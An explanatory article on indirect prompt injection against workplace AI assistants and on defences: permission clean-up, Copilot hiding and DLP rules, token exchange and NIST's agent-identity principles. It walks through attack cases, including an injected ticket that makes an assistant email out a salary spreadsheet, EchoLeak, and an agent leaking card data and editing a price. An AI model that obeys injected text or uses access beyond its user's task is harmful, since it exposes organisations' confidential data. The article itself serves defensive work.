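# Limiting what AI assistants can see and do with an organisation's sensitive data

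## How an assistant reads company data and how injected text misuses that access

A workplace AI assistant is a language model connected to an organisation's data and software. It answers questions using information from mail, shared files, chats and business systems, and can often take actions such as sending messages or editing records. Organisations have a reason to give it broad access, because it is of little use if it cannot find the right file.

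However, some of the text an assistant reads comes from outsiders, and a language model may follow instructions hidden in it as if its user had given them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection ("injection" from here on). The outsider doesn't need a password or access to the company's network, because the assistant already has valid access. Nobody has found a dependable way to make models ignore such instructions, so much of the practical work is limiting what an assistant can see and do.

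### One request, step by step

A hypothetical firm with 600 staff has connected its assistant to mail, files and support tickets. One of its analysts can open 40,000 files: 9,000 because of her team or projects, and 31,000 only because somebody shared them with all staff.

She asks the assistant which customers complained about late deliveries last month and what the firm promised them. The software around the model sends it her question, the developer's standing instructions and a list of tools, which are operations the assistant can call, such as searching files or sending a message. The model only writes a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives the search terms. Ordinary software then runs the search through a connector, which links the assistant to another system. The connector presents an access token, a credential that lets software use a service within stated limits.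 The ticket system checks that the token is valid and returns whatever matches the search.

The software adds the returned text to the model's context, which is all the text the model works from when it produces its next output. The model then either writes an answer or calls another tool. For this question, it might repeat this cycle three or four times, reading tickets first, then mail to see what colleagues replied, then a file with the refund policy. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents generally as models that complete a task by calling tools repeatedly in a loop.

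Answering her question requires perhaps twenty items, but the assistant's reach, meaning all the data it could retrieve in the session, is far larger. If it works with her permissions, it can retrieve any of the 40,000 files, everything in her mailbox and every ticket she can see.

Customers wrote the tickets, and outsiders wrote much of the mail. Text that an outsider could have written or altered is untrusted content. Suppose that one ticket contains a complaint and also an instruction for any AI system that reads it to find the salary spreadsheet and copy it into a reply to the customer. The instruction enters the model's context alongside the analyst's question. If the model follows it, it next searches for salary files. The search succeeds because the token is valid and the spreadsheet happens to be open to all staff, and the reply tool then sends the contents to the customer. The connector,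 the token and the file permissions have all worked as the firm configured them.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

This attack is similar to SQL injection, which software engineers already know. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. The well-known fix is for the developer to send the command and the user's input separately (a "parameterised query"), so the database engine never interprets the input as a command.

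A language model has no internal separation between instructions and data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains in his December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from the text so far. The developer's instructions, the analyst's question and the customer's ticket all reach it as one sequence. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) identifies the same cause in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*: once a model is processing tokens, it cannot take their source into account. Willison compares the problem to SQL injection, but David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because he worries it will lead engineers to expect the same kind of fix.

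Developers can still make injection attacks less likely to succeed by marking untrusted passages, training models to prioritise the real instructions, or running a detector over incoming text. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one, though he accepts that some make attacks harder. He is more wary of filters that block known phrases, because attackers can endlessly reword an injection.

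A further difficulty is that people often want an assistant to act on instructions in what it reads. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that a user asks to summarise an issue in a software project. It finds that the issue depends on a second one and decides to summarise both. The user didn't ask for this, but the text the agent read changed the task for the better. Agents also rely on instructions in tool descriptions to learn how to use the tools. A model that ignored every instruction in retrieved text would be safer but much less useful. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish helpful cases from harmful ones by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but it is hard for current systems to establish where an instruction came from.

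Training therefore makes safe behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a safeguard that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, and point out that an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts would give the attacker about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a persistent attacker would probably do better because they can learn from each failure.

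The NCSC's published position follows from the same reasoning. David C wrote that there is a good chance prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way that SQL injection was, and that the best to hope for is to reduce the likelihood or impact of attacks. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. The centre's later advice is consistent with this. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC published interim guidance on 20 August 2026 telling organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework and, for higher-risk deployments, to restrict access to the resources a task requires. The centre is still preparing formal guidance to replace it.

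### The confused deputy

Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. In the example, the customer cannot open the salary spreadsheet, but the customer's text has steered an assistant that can.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario in which an organisation lets an agent handle procurement. The organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. Because the actions run under the agent's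 trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate and the organisation is slow to notice.

An engineer can usually repair a classic confused deputy by making it check on whose behalf each request comes. That check is difficult with an assistant, because the model mixes everybody's text together before it produces a request. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason. Giving the assistant only the permissions of the person who asked does not remove the problem. In the invented firm, the assistant stayed within the analyst's permissions but used them on a customer's behalf.

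### Least privilege, compromise and consequence

The standard answer to over-powerful deputies is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes it as control AC-6 in its catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53. AC-6 covers both users and processes that act on their behalf, a description that fits AI assistants well. In May 2026 guidance, the NCSC advises giving agents the minimum access they need for the shortest time required, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

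This is harder to apply to an assistant than to a phone app. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and a reviewer can check the list against the code. An assistant receives its tasks in ordinary language, and the next task may be different. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on an issue in a software project, saying that the work is done. The agent should be allowed to open that issue and write in its comment box, but not to use anything else in the project or the browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. By then, its context may already contain untrusted text that could influence any automatic attempt to work out the new permissions.

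Organisations more often give assistants too much access than too little. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners mention a calendar bot that can see all meeting data when it needs only the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The analyst's 31,000 files are another example of excessive access. She has very likely never opened most of them, and while she was the only one searching, her access did limited harm. An assistant can search them all in seconds, and text she has not read can prompt it to do so.

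A compromise occurs when injected text leads the model to choose an action outside the user's task. The consequence is the harm that follows when the software carries out that action. Better training and detection are meant to prevent the compromise, while access limits mainly reduce the consequence. If the firm closes access to the 31,000 files, the ticket is just as likely to make the model search for the salary spreadsheet, but the search will return nothing.

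Some access limits also make compromise rarer. An assistant that cannot read mail from strangers, for example, will not encounter injections in that mail. The fall from 40,000 accessible files to 9,000 does not measure the fall in risk, because the remaining files may still include the most sensitive one.

To estimate how much damage an attack could do, David C advises assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the assistant's tools. He also relays a remedy from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is attractive, but taken literally it would forbid the analyst's own question, which needs customer tickets and internal mail in the same session. The joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners is stricter still. It recommends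 agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, a description that hardly fits the work of an assistant that can read a whole company's mail.

### Three conditions for data theft

Willison names three conditions that together make data theft possible: the system has access to private data, it takes in text from a potential attacker, and it can send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". One example he gives is EchoLeak, a zero-click attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025.

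A designer can block the theft by removing just one of the three conditions. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) therefore recommends breaking a task into parts that each lack at least one of them. Counting conditions by connector can mislead, though, because one connector can supply several. In the invented firm, the mailbox alone supplies all three, since it holds confidential correspondence, accepts messages from anyone and can send. The ticket system comes close, since it holds customers' personal details, takes in text from customers and sends replies. Data can also leave by routes that people don't think of as sending, such as a link or an image that loads from an outside server.

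The test covers only data theft. In the procurement scenario, the attacker changed contracts and approved payments without needing to take any confidential data out of the organisation. An assistant that can write, pay or delete needs limits on those actions even if every way of sending data out is blocked.

### How often injections occur, and what they aim at

Most research on injection has examined whether attacks can work, but *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) counts the injections already online. Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases, then validated the matches through a partly manual process. In 1.2 billion web addresses, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages per million. Site operators themselves had placed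 about 81% of these injections. Two further sources, which index internet-facing servers, brought the total to 15,387.

The aims were not what a security team would expect. One injection could count under more than one heading:

| Apparent aim | Injections | Share of 15,387 |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting or degrading the AI system | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 27% |
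| Exposing automated visitors | 3,096 | 20% |
| Overriding the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% |

Of the 13 theft attempts, nine targeted the system's standing instructions and four secrets. Khodayari and colleagues found that such attempts were aimed mainly at customer-support agents, which may have access to user data and internal systems.

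They also tested whether the injections work by giving 100 of them, each in four formats, to 13 models asked only to summarise the page. Models followed the injected text in 3.9% of runs on plain text and in 1.1% or fewer on the other formats, although some of that difference arose because long inputs exceeded the models' capacity and caused errors. Small models complied most often, at 8% on plain text. Closed-source commercial models complied in 5 of 800 runs. In six runs across the whole experiment, a model identified the injection but still complied, so detection alone isn't reliable protection.

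These results should reassure a company somewhat about casual browsing. The counts are a lower bound, since a phrase search misses unfamiliar wording and most languages other than English, and Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found malicious injections rising by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. A larger limitation is that the crawl did not cover company mail, files or tickets, and the models tested had no tools to misuse. Most web injections of this kind are boilerplate aimed at any crawler (54 templates account for 95% of them), but an attacker who wants one firm's data can send an injection to that firm directly.

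Injections turn up in ordinary working documents. Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, describes two from litigation. Lawyers in Brazil put an instruction to the court's AI system into a petition, and the system flagged and blocked it. In Connecticut, a man representing himself hid text in his filings instructing any AI reviewer to side with him. The court said it did not use AI to review filings, and withdrew his electronic filing privileges. Smith points out that the opposing solicitor is the reader most likely to put such a document through an assistant. Both attempts were meant to sway the assistant's judgement, not to exploit its access to data, so limiting that access would have done little against either.

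### AgentDojo and the attack success rate

Researchers test defences with simulated attacks rather than waiting for real ones. Many use AgentDojo, a test suite that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a messaging service, a bank account and a travel agency, each with tools and data for an assistant to use. The original version has 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. Each test case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. As the assistant works on the task, its tools return data containing text that directs it towards the attacker's goal. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts and messages for changes.

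The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. If 63 of the 629 attacks succeed, the rate is 10%. AgentDojo also measures how many user tasks the assistant completes, with and without attacks. Both kinds of figure are needed because an assistant that refused every tool call would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless.

An attack success rate falls if the model ignores the injected text, but also if the model obeys it and an outside check blocks the resulting message. Two defences with the same rate can therefore leave a firm with quite different risks. The rate also gives every case equal weight, whether the attacker obtained a calendar entry or moved money, and it depends on which attacks the testers chose. A low rate against a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that the defence will stop an attacker who studies it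 and adapts.

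## Finding and reducing the data an assistant can reach

An organisation can reduce the harm from a successful prompt injection without changing the assistant, by restricting files that more people can open than need to. Security teams call this excess access oversharing, and it often predates the assistant by years. Before the assistant, an employee who wanted the salary spreadsheet had to suspect that it existed, find it and discover that she could open it. Now she can ask the assistant a general question about pay and get the spreadsheet's contents in the answer.

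Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, works with the permissions of whoever is asking, so its search returns only what that person may open (permission-aware retrieval). Microsoft lists oversharing among the most common risks of deploying it. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* gives the example of a finance analyst who has always had access to a payroll bonus file but never looked for it. When she asks Copilot to summarise compensation trends, it uses the file.

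A joke on TikTok brought the problem to a wider audience in late 2026, and John (2026) used it as the starting point for a Fortune report, *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*. In the sketch, as retold in People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, a worker asks Copilot for help with her performance goals and learns that her job may end in February. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security firm Zenity, told Fortune that such cases are common in real life. He said that designers of permission systems relied on friction to deter curious people, but that agents don't get frustrated or tired.

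Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* warns that an attacker who takes over a single account can use AI to search every document that account can open.

### How much oversharing there is

*Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Ke and Minasyan, 2026), a presentation by two Microsoft product managers, lists the usual ways files become open to everyone in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared sites and files. Somebody sets a site to public, leaves "everyone" as the default sharing option, or grants access to a built-in group that contains all staff. Permission inheritance can also break. A folder normally takes its permissions from the site around it, but once somebody gives it separate permissions, tightening the site's permissions no longer affects the folder. Petri adds sharing links that never expire and people who change jobs but keep their old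 access "for a while".

The best-known figures on oversharing come from companies that sell tools for fixing it. Concentric AI, a data-security vendor, reported that 16% of business-critical data is overshared in the average organisation using Microsoft 365, according to Petri. It also found that Copilot accessed almost three million confidential records per organisation in the first half of 2025, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization* (2025). Legitimate use can also involve many confidential records, as when an assistant helps a finance team with finance files, and the second figure does not show how many of the records users should not have been able to see.

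Vendors' survey results differ on how much the problem has delayed deployment. In July 2026, CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* reported that 66% of enterprises had delayed or cancelled Copilot over fears for confidential SharePoint data. CoreView surveyed 279 Microsoft 365 decision-makers, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Two-thirds of firms delay Copilot over SharePoint risks*. Three quarters of top executives had ordered a delay, compared with 60% of managers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*. ShareGate, another vendor, found that 93% of organisations had fully or partly deployed Copilot. Nearly one in three of those using AI in Microsoft 365 told ShareGate they had already had an AI-driven data exposure, according to HRD's *AI governance gap exposes sensitive Microsoft 365 data*.

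Both surveys could be right, since a firm can delay a roll-out and later complete part of it. Still, neither vendor is neutral, and "exposure" in a survey answer may mean anything from a colleague's pay slip to a serious leak.

Gartner, a research firm that advises technology buyers, has less of a stake in the clean-up market. In its *Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024), 60% of respondents were running pilots and only 6% had finished one and were moving to large-scale use. Its *The State of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024) adds that security work took more effort than organisations had expected. A year later, Moore (2025), in *Gartner*, reported from a conference in Sydney that 40% of 187 IT leaders said they were piloting. The Gartner analyst speaking there said that most organisations were waiting to see where Copilot made sense, and that it was still hard to show a return that justified full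 deployment. Oversharing is therefore only part of the reason for slow roll-outs. All these figures describe exposed data or delayed projects, not how often an injection has reached an overshared file.

### Finding the files that matter most

The first step is to list every data store the assistant can search. For the invented firm of 600 staff, these are SharePoint sites, personal file storage, mailboxes, chats and the ticket system. The ticket system is easy to forget because it has its own permissions, which a SharePoint report won't cover.

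Next, the firm looks for content that is open to everyone. Microsoft includes SharePoint Advanced Management, a set of tools, with Copilot licences. Its assessment flags sites with oversized audiences, broken permission inheritance, no owner or no recent activity. Microsoft Purview looks for sensitive data in overshared sites. These reports show the broad patterns well enough to start work. However, in the Gartner research note *How SharePoint Advanced Management Impacts Copilot Governance*, Satterfield (2025) warns that application architects may find the granularity of SharePoint Advanced Management limiting.

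The firm then has to rank what it has found. For example, suppose 1,000 of the analyst's 40,000 files are confidential, and 300 of those are among the 31,000 open to all staff.

| | Before | After closing the 31,000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files within the analyst's reach | 40,000 | 9,000 | −77.5% |
| Confidential files within her reach | 1,000 | 700 | −30% |
| Chance that the customer's ticket compromises the model | unchanged | unchanged | none |

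A manager who hears that reach has fallen by 77.5% will probably overestimate the gain. Most of the closed files were canteen menus and old slide decks, and the analyst can still open the 700 confidential files that came with her team and projects. The firm could have achieved the same 30% cut in the confidential files she can reach by closing only the 300 confidential files that were open to everyone, which are under 1% of all the files open to everyone. Closing the most sensitive files first gets most of the benefit early. The other 30,700 are still worth closing eventually, because whoever ranked the files will have missed some confidential ones.

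In another respect, the 30% is too low. It counts only one person's reach, and an attacker may not care whose assistant finds the salary spreadsheet. While the file is open to all staff, an injection could retrieve it through any of 600 people's sessions. If the firm restricts it to the six people in human resources who use it, the attacker has to get text into one of those six people's sessions. That leaves far fewer targets, but an attack is still possible because people in human resources routinely open CVs from strangers.

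### Hiding a site or removing the permission

Correcting permissions takes time because somebody who knows the content has to decide who needs it. Microsoft's deployment guide therefore tells administrators to hide the riskiest sites from Copilot first, correct the permissions, and then make the sites visible to Copilot again.

Microsoft calls the hiding feature Restricted Content Discovery. According to *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026), from Office 365 IT Pros, an independent site for Microsoft 365 administrators, Copilot finds SharePoint files by querying Microsoft's search service. When an administrator switches the feature on for a site, the search results leave out that site's files, so Copilot cannot use them in an answer.

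Hiding a site leaves its permissions unchanged. An employee who has a link to a file on the site can still open it, and so can an intruder using her password. Another company's assistant, connected to the same files with her permissions, might also retrieve it if its connector doesn't go through Microsoft's search. Removing her permission to the file prevents all three.

Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* also describes gaps in hiding sites. The feature does not cover OneDrive, where staff keep their personal work files. Copilot can still summarise a document that the user has open in Word. A site with more than 500,000 items can take over a week to disappear from results. For about two years, a file from a hidden site could still appear if the user had recently viewed, edited or shared it. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a change to stop this.

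For sites that should stay closed, such as payroll, Microsoft offers a stronger setting called Restricted Access Control. It limits the whole site to a named group and overrides any wider sharing of individual files. Ke and Minasyan say that it applies to Copilot, and Microsoft extended it to general search results in July 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). It is the better choice wherever the firm already knows who belongs in the group, because it changes who can open the files without anyone having to repair each broken folder.

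People disagree about how much to hide. Microsoft cautions that hiding too much makes Copilot's answers incomplete or inaccurate because it has less to work from. Office 365 IT Pros' *Restricting Access is The Most Important Step* (2026) advises administrators to start with a handful of licences and hide any site they have doubts about, then reopen sites when somebody shows a business need. Hiding more seems right for the first months, because an administrator can reopen a site when colleagues complain but can't undo a leak of the board minutes.

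A firm that buys its assistant from another vendor should ask the same questions about any "exclude" setting. Does it change who can open the files, or only what the assistant's search returns? Which stores does it leave out, and how soon does it take effect?

### Labels and data-loss rules

Hiding applies to whole sites, but a site of otherwise harmless files may hold one sensitive contract. For single items, Microsoft relies on sensitivity labels, markers such as "Confidential" that staff or software attach to a file or email.

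A label on a file may not restrict Copilot by itself. In *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, Bertram (2026) tells administrators to check which usage rights the label grants and whether a data-loss rule for Copilot refers to the label before they promise the legal department that Copilot cannot read a file. A data-loss rule is an automatic check that blocks certain uses of certain content. Many firms could have the label without the rule and assume their files are protected.

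When the rule is in place, Copilot does not use the item's content but may still cite the item, and a title such as "Redundancies, Leeds office" can itself reveal sensitive information. According to Microsoft's documentation, the rule does not cover calendar invitations or emails dated before 1 January 2025. Data-loss rules also do not scan the contents of files that users upload into a prompt. Microsoft announced in *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) that from April the rules would extend to labelled Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever they are stored, including on a laptop.

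Files that nobody labelled are a larger weakness. Microsoft recommends default labels and automatic labelling. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft also plans a rule, estimated for January 2027, that would exclude unlabelled files and emails from its Cowork assistant's answers if Purview has already classified them as sensitive. Automatic classification will make mistakes too, but it does not depend on authors remembering to choose a label.

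### The label fault of early 2026

Early in 2026, Copilot Chat summarised confidential emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, even though customers had correctly set up labels and rules to prevent this. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's service advisory, which attributes the failure to a "code issue" but does not explain how the error came about.

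The Stack, a technology news site, compiled a timeline from Microsoft's alerts. Microsoft logged the problem on 3 February and began deploying a patch within three hours. A week later it said the problem had begun on 21 January, so the rules had been failing for almost two weeks before Microsoft logged it. On 19 February it was still monitoring the fix's rollout to the last affected customers. The first alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", and few people noticed the alert until the press reported it two weeks later.

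Microsoft told The Stack that the user had written the emails and that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This is a fair defence against the charge that Copilot showed one employee's mail to another, but a weaker one against injection, which works through the employee's own access. For those weeks, the assistant could again reach mail that firms believed they had blocked, and there was no change in their settings to alert them. Microsoft did not answer when The Stack asked whether any data had left an organisation, and neither account describes a theft.

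Tony Redmond, who runs Office 365 for IT Pros, told The Stack that the fault doesn't make labels or data-loss rules bad. But Harry Mylonas, a governance architect at Amazon Web Services, thinks most executives believe that applying a label satisfies their duty of care. He thinks the incident shows that their security is only as good as the provider's latest code change.

Both are persuasive, so an organisation should treat a label as a second barrier behind correct permissions. Permissions can't keep the assistant out of a mailbox, however, because the analyst must be able to open her own sent mail. Only a rule keeps the assistant away from it. The firm can shrink the mailbox by deleting old mail on a schedule. It can also test the rule, as Redmond did by sending a labelled message about a fictitious Project Bunny and asking Copilot about it. The test needs a message in every folder, because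 this fault affected only two folders and a test in the inbox would have missed it.

### Keeping outsiders' mail out of the assistant's search

One of Microsoft's newer rules stops Copilot from using email from outside the organisation. Unlike the rest of the clean-up, this makes compromise itself less likely. EchoLeak, the zero-click attack on Copilot, began with an external email, and the rule would probably have kept it out of the model's context.

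Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) reports a test in which Copilot, with the DLP rule on, could not find a message from Google that was still in the author's inbox. The rule also applies to mail that arrived before the administrator switched it on, so users may get a different answer to a question they asked last week.

The rule has a drawback for people who work with customers or suppliers, since much of what they need to know arrives by email from outside. It identifies outsiders by the sender's domain, and treats sister companies as outsiders if they run separate Microsoft 365 systems. Office 365 IT Pros suggest applying it only to likely targets such as executives, through a feature called administrative units. Microsoft's general documentation on Copilot rules has described administrative units as unsupported, so a firm should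 try this on a test account before relying on it.

The rule is off by default and still in preview. In November 2026, Microsoft moved general release from early 2027 to June 2027, according to its *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026). The rule would not have helped the analyst, because that injection came in a support ticket. It also does not cover files shared by outsiders or mail from a colleague's hijacked account.

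### Repeating the work

Oversharing recurs because staff create new sites and links every day, and each can repeat the old mistakes. To reduce this, Microsoft's guide recommends changing the defaults by switching off or restricting links that work for the whole company or for anyone, requiring a label on every new site, and limiting business-critical sites to a named group from the day they open. Archiving inactive sites also helps, because Copilot does not process archived content.

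Bargury doubts that any of this will be enough. He compares keeping sensitive data away from agents to a game of Whac-a-Mole, and would rather assume they will find it and concentrate on detecting misuse and reacting quickly. His company sells security for AI agents, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but he is right that a clean-up never finishes. However, detection happens only after the assistant has found the file, and a single message can leak a salary spreadsheet, so it is easier to restrict access to the file beforehand than to catch the message.

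Hiding sites needs regular checks as much as permissions do, because site administrators can turn it off if the firm has delegated that power to them, and Microsoft can withdraw the feature. Restricted SharePoint Search, an older way of limiting what Copilot and search can find, will stop working after 31 January 2027. Microsoft's *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026) says that the company will not carry customers' settings over to the newer feature, and that content they had restricted may become discoverable again if they do nothing. A firm that hid its sites this way without correcting the underlying permissions has until that date to correct them.

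## Choosing whose permissions the assistant uses

Cleaning up file permissions settles what each employee can open. The firm must then decide whose permissions the assistant uses. An access token can represent the employee who asked, an account that serves everyone, or the assistant itself. The choice determines how much an injection can retrieve and how easily an investigator could later work out what happened.

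### Three models of access

Under delegated access, the assistant acts with the permissions of the user who asked, as Microsoft 365 Copilot does. Under a shared service account, the firm runs every request through one account with enough access to serve all users. Under a separate identity, the assistant has its own account and keys, and an administrator grants it only the permissions its job requires.

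Suppose that the invented firm of 600 people holds 250,000 files in all.

| | Delegated access | Shared service account | Separate identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an injection can reach | Whatever the user can open (40,000 files for the analyst before the clean-up) | Whatever the account can open, perhaps all 250,000 files | Whatever the administrator granted, such as one ticket queue |
| What the logs show | The user, plus the assistant if it has its own credential | The account, but not who asked | The assistant, plus whoever started the job if the software records it |
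| When it suits | Answering one person's questions | Material that every user may see, such as a staff handbook | Unattended jobs with a fixed purpose |

AWS's *Agent identity and permission management*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, distinguishes agents that work for a user from agents started by a schedule, an alarm or another agent. An agent working for a user should be able to do no more than that user is permitted to do. An agent that sorts tickets overnight isn't working for a particular user, so it needs its own permissions.

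Delegated access gives an assistant as much power as its user, which is a lot when the user is a system administrator. Some people set it up badly by giving the assistant their password or running it on a laptop under their own account. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* describes both habits as common and warns that they leave gaps in accountability. If the salary spreadsheet leaks, the log records that the analyst opened it, and nobody can tell whether she or the assistant did.

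A shared service account is often the quickest to set up, but any user's session then works with the whole account's access unless other software narrows it. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), from the security company Tenable, demonstrates what can happen with a travel-booking agent that its researchers built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents without writing code. They connected the agent to a SharePoint file of invented customers and card numbers and gave it a tool that fetched a reservation by its number. When a researcher playing a customer asked for several reservations by number, the agent called the tool repeatedly and returned other customers' card details. The agent could also edit reservations, including the price, so the researcher cut the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0.

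The main fault was in authorisation, although Tenable calls this prompt injection. The researchers typed their requests into the chat rather than planting text for the agent to find, and by Tenable's account the request for other people's records needed no trick. Tenable does not say whose credentials the agent used, but the agent could evidently open every reservation regardless of which customer was chatting, as it could if it used a shared account. A reservation system that checked each record against the customer's identity would have blocked requests for other people's records. Tenable also recommends limiting edits to the fields that need them, which would have prevented changes to the price.

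A separate identity avoids this problem only while the agent's job stays narrow. If an administrator adds access whenever a task fails, and many people can give the agent work, the identity becomes, in effect, a shared service account. Good record-keeping helps prevent this. In guidance reported by the technology news site TechInformed, government agencies ask developers to give each agent its own keys or certificates, and operators to keep a registry and refuse any agent not listed in it.

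For an assistant that answers employees' questions, it is probably best to combine delegated access with a separate identity for the assistant, so that a request succeeds only if both the user and the assistant have permission. If the firm never grants the assistant access to the payroll folder, a human resources manager can still open payroll files herself, but a prompt injection in her session cannot use the assistant to get them. The log can then record both the user and the assistant, but it won't show which customer's ticket caused the search. To identify that customer, an investigator needs a record of what the model read before each tool call.

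### Exchanging the user's token for a narrower one

Combining the two identities takes some machinery. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* names token exchange and "on-behalf-of" flows as the way to delegate access to agents. Both build on OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for letting one service act for a user on another. In the invented firm, an exchange could work as follows:

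1. The analyst signs in, and the firm's sign-in service gives the assistant's software a token that represents her.
2. The model calls the ticket search. The assistant's software sends her token to the sign-in service, along with the assistant's own credential, and requests a token for the ticket system.
3. The sign-in service checks that her account is still active, that this assistant may act for her, and that the firm's rules allow the access requested.
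4. It issues a new token that only the ticket system accepts. The token permits reading but not writing, expires after five minutes, and names the analyst as the user and the assistant as the party acting for her.
5. The ticket system checks the token and returns the tickets that she may see.

The software keeps both tokens away from the model, so no injected text can make the model print them.

A thief can also do less with a narrow token. NIST warns that anyone who obtains an ordinary "bearer" token can use it, and recommends tying each token to a cryptographic key that the sender must prove it holds. In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

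However, an injection can do harm without stealing a token. When the ticket's hidden instruction makes the model search for salaries, the assistant's software could request another exchange for the file store. Token exchange limits the damage only if the sign-in service has a rule that blocks this second request. For example, the firm could deny file-store tokens to any session opened from the customer-support screen.

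Traditional tokens make such rules hard to write because their scopes are coarse. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension that allows more specific permissions, and to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development. Transaction Tokens are meant to carry the limits over when one agent passes work to another, so that permissions shrink at each handover. The organisation still has to decide which permissions each kind of session needs.

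### NIST's proposals for agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is trying to turn these pieces into a standard practice. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), invited views on how organisations should identify agents and authorise their actions, and drew more than 600 responses. In October, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) set out ten principles that draw on those responses.

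According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST says every agent should have an identity distinct from its users' and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The system should keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try, and should log its actions in a record the agent cannot alter. NIST thinks that stopping a confused deputy takes a combination of delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions, which fixed rules make the same way every time.

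That seems right, since delegation alone left the analyst's assistant vulnerable to the customer's ticket. But NIST concedes that current standards and products do not meet every principle. In November 2026, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project as soliciting comments ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that US federal agencies must now use for AI). A practice guide with worked examples will follow laboratory demonstrations. Until then, buyers can use the principles to question vendors, but not as proof that a product is safe.

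### How permission-aware retrieval works

Token exchange works well when the assistant queries a system that enforces its own permissions. Many assistants instead search an index, which is a copy of the organisation's text prepared for fast searching. The index has to reproduce the permissions of every system it draws on.

To build the index, a program with wide read access splits the documents in each data store into passages. It converts each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning (an embedding), so that a search can match related ideas as well as identical words. It also stores a copy of the document's access list with each passage, naming the people and groups who may open the document.

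When the analyst asks a question, the system looks up her groups, converts her question into numbers and finds the closest passages. It keeps only passages whose access list includes her or one of her groups, then adds these to the model's context. The system therefore collects data using a service account's permissions, but uses the user's permissions to decide which passages the model receives. If the filter fails, any user's session may reach everything in the index.

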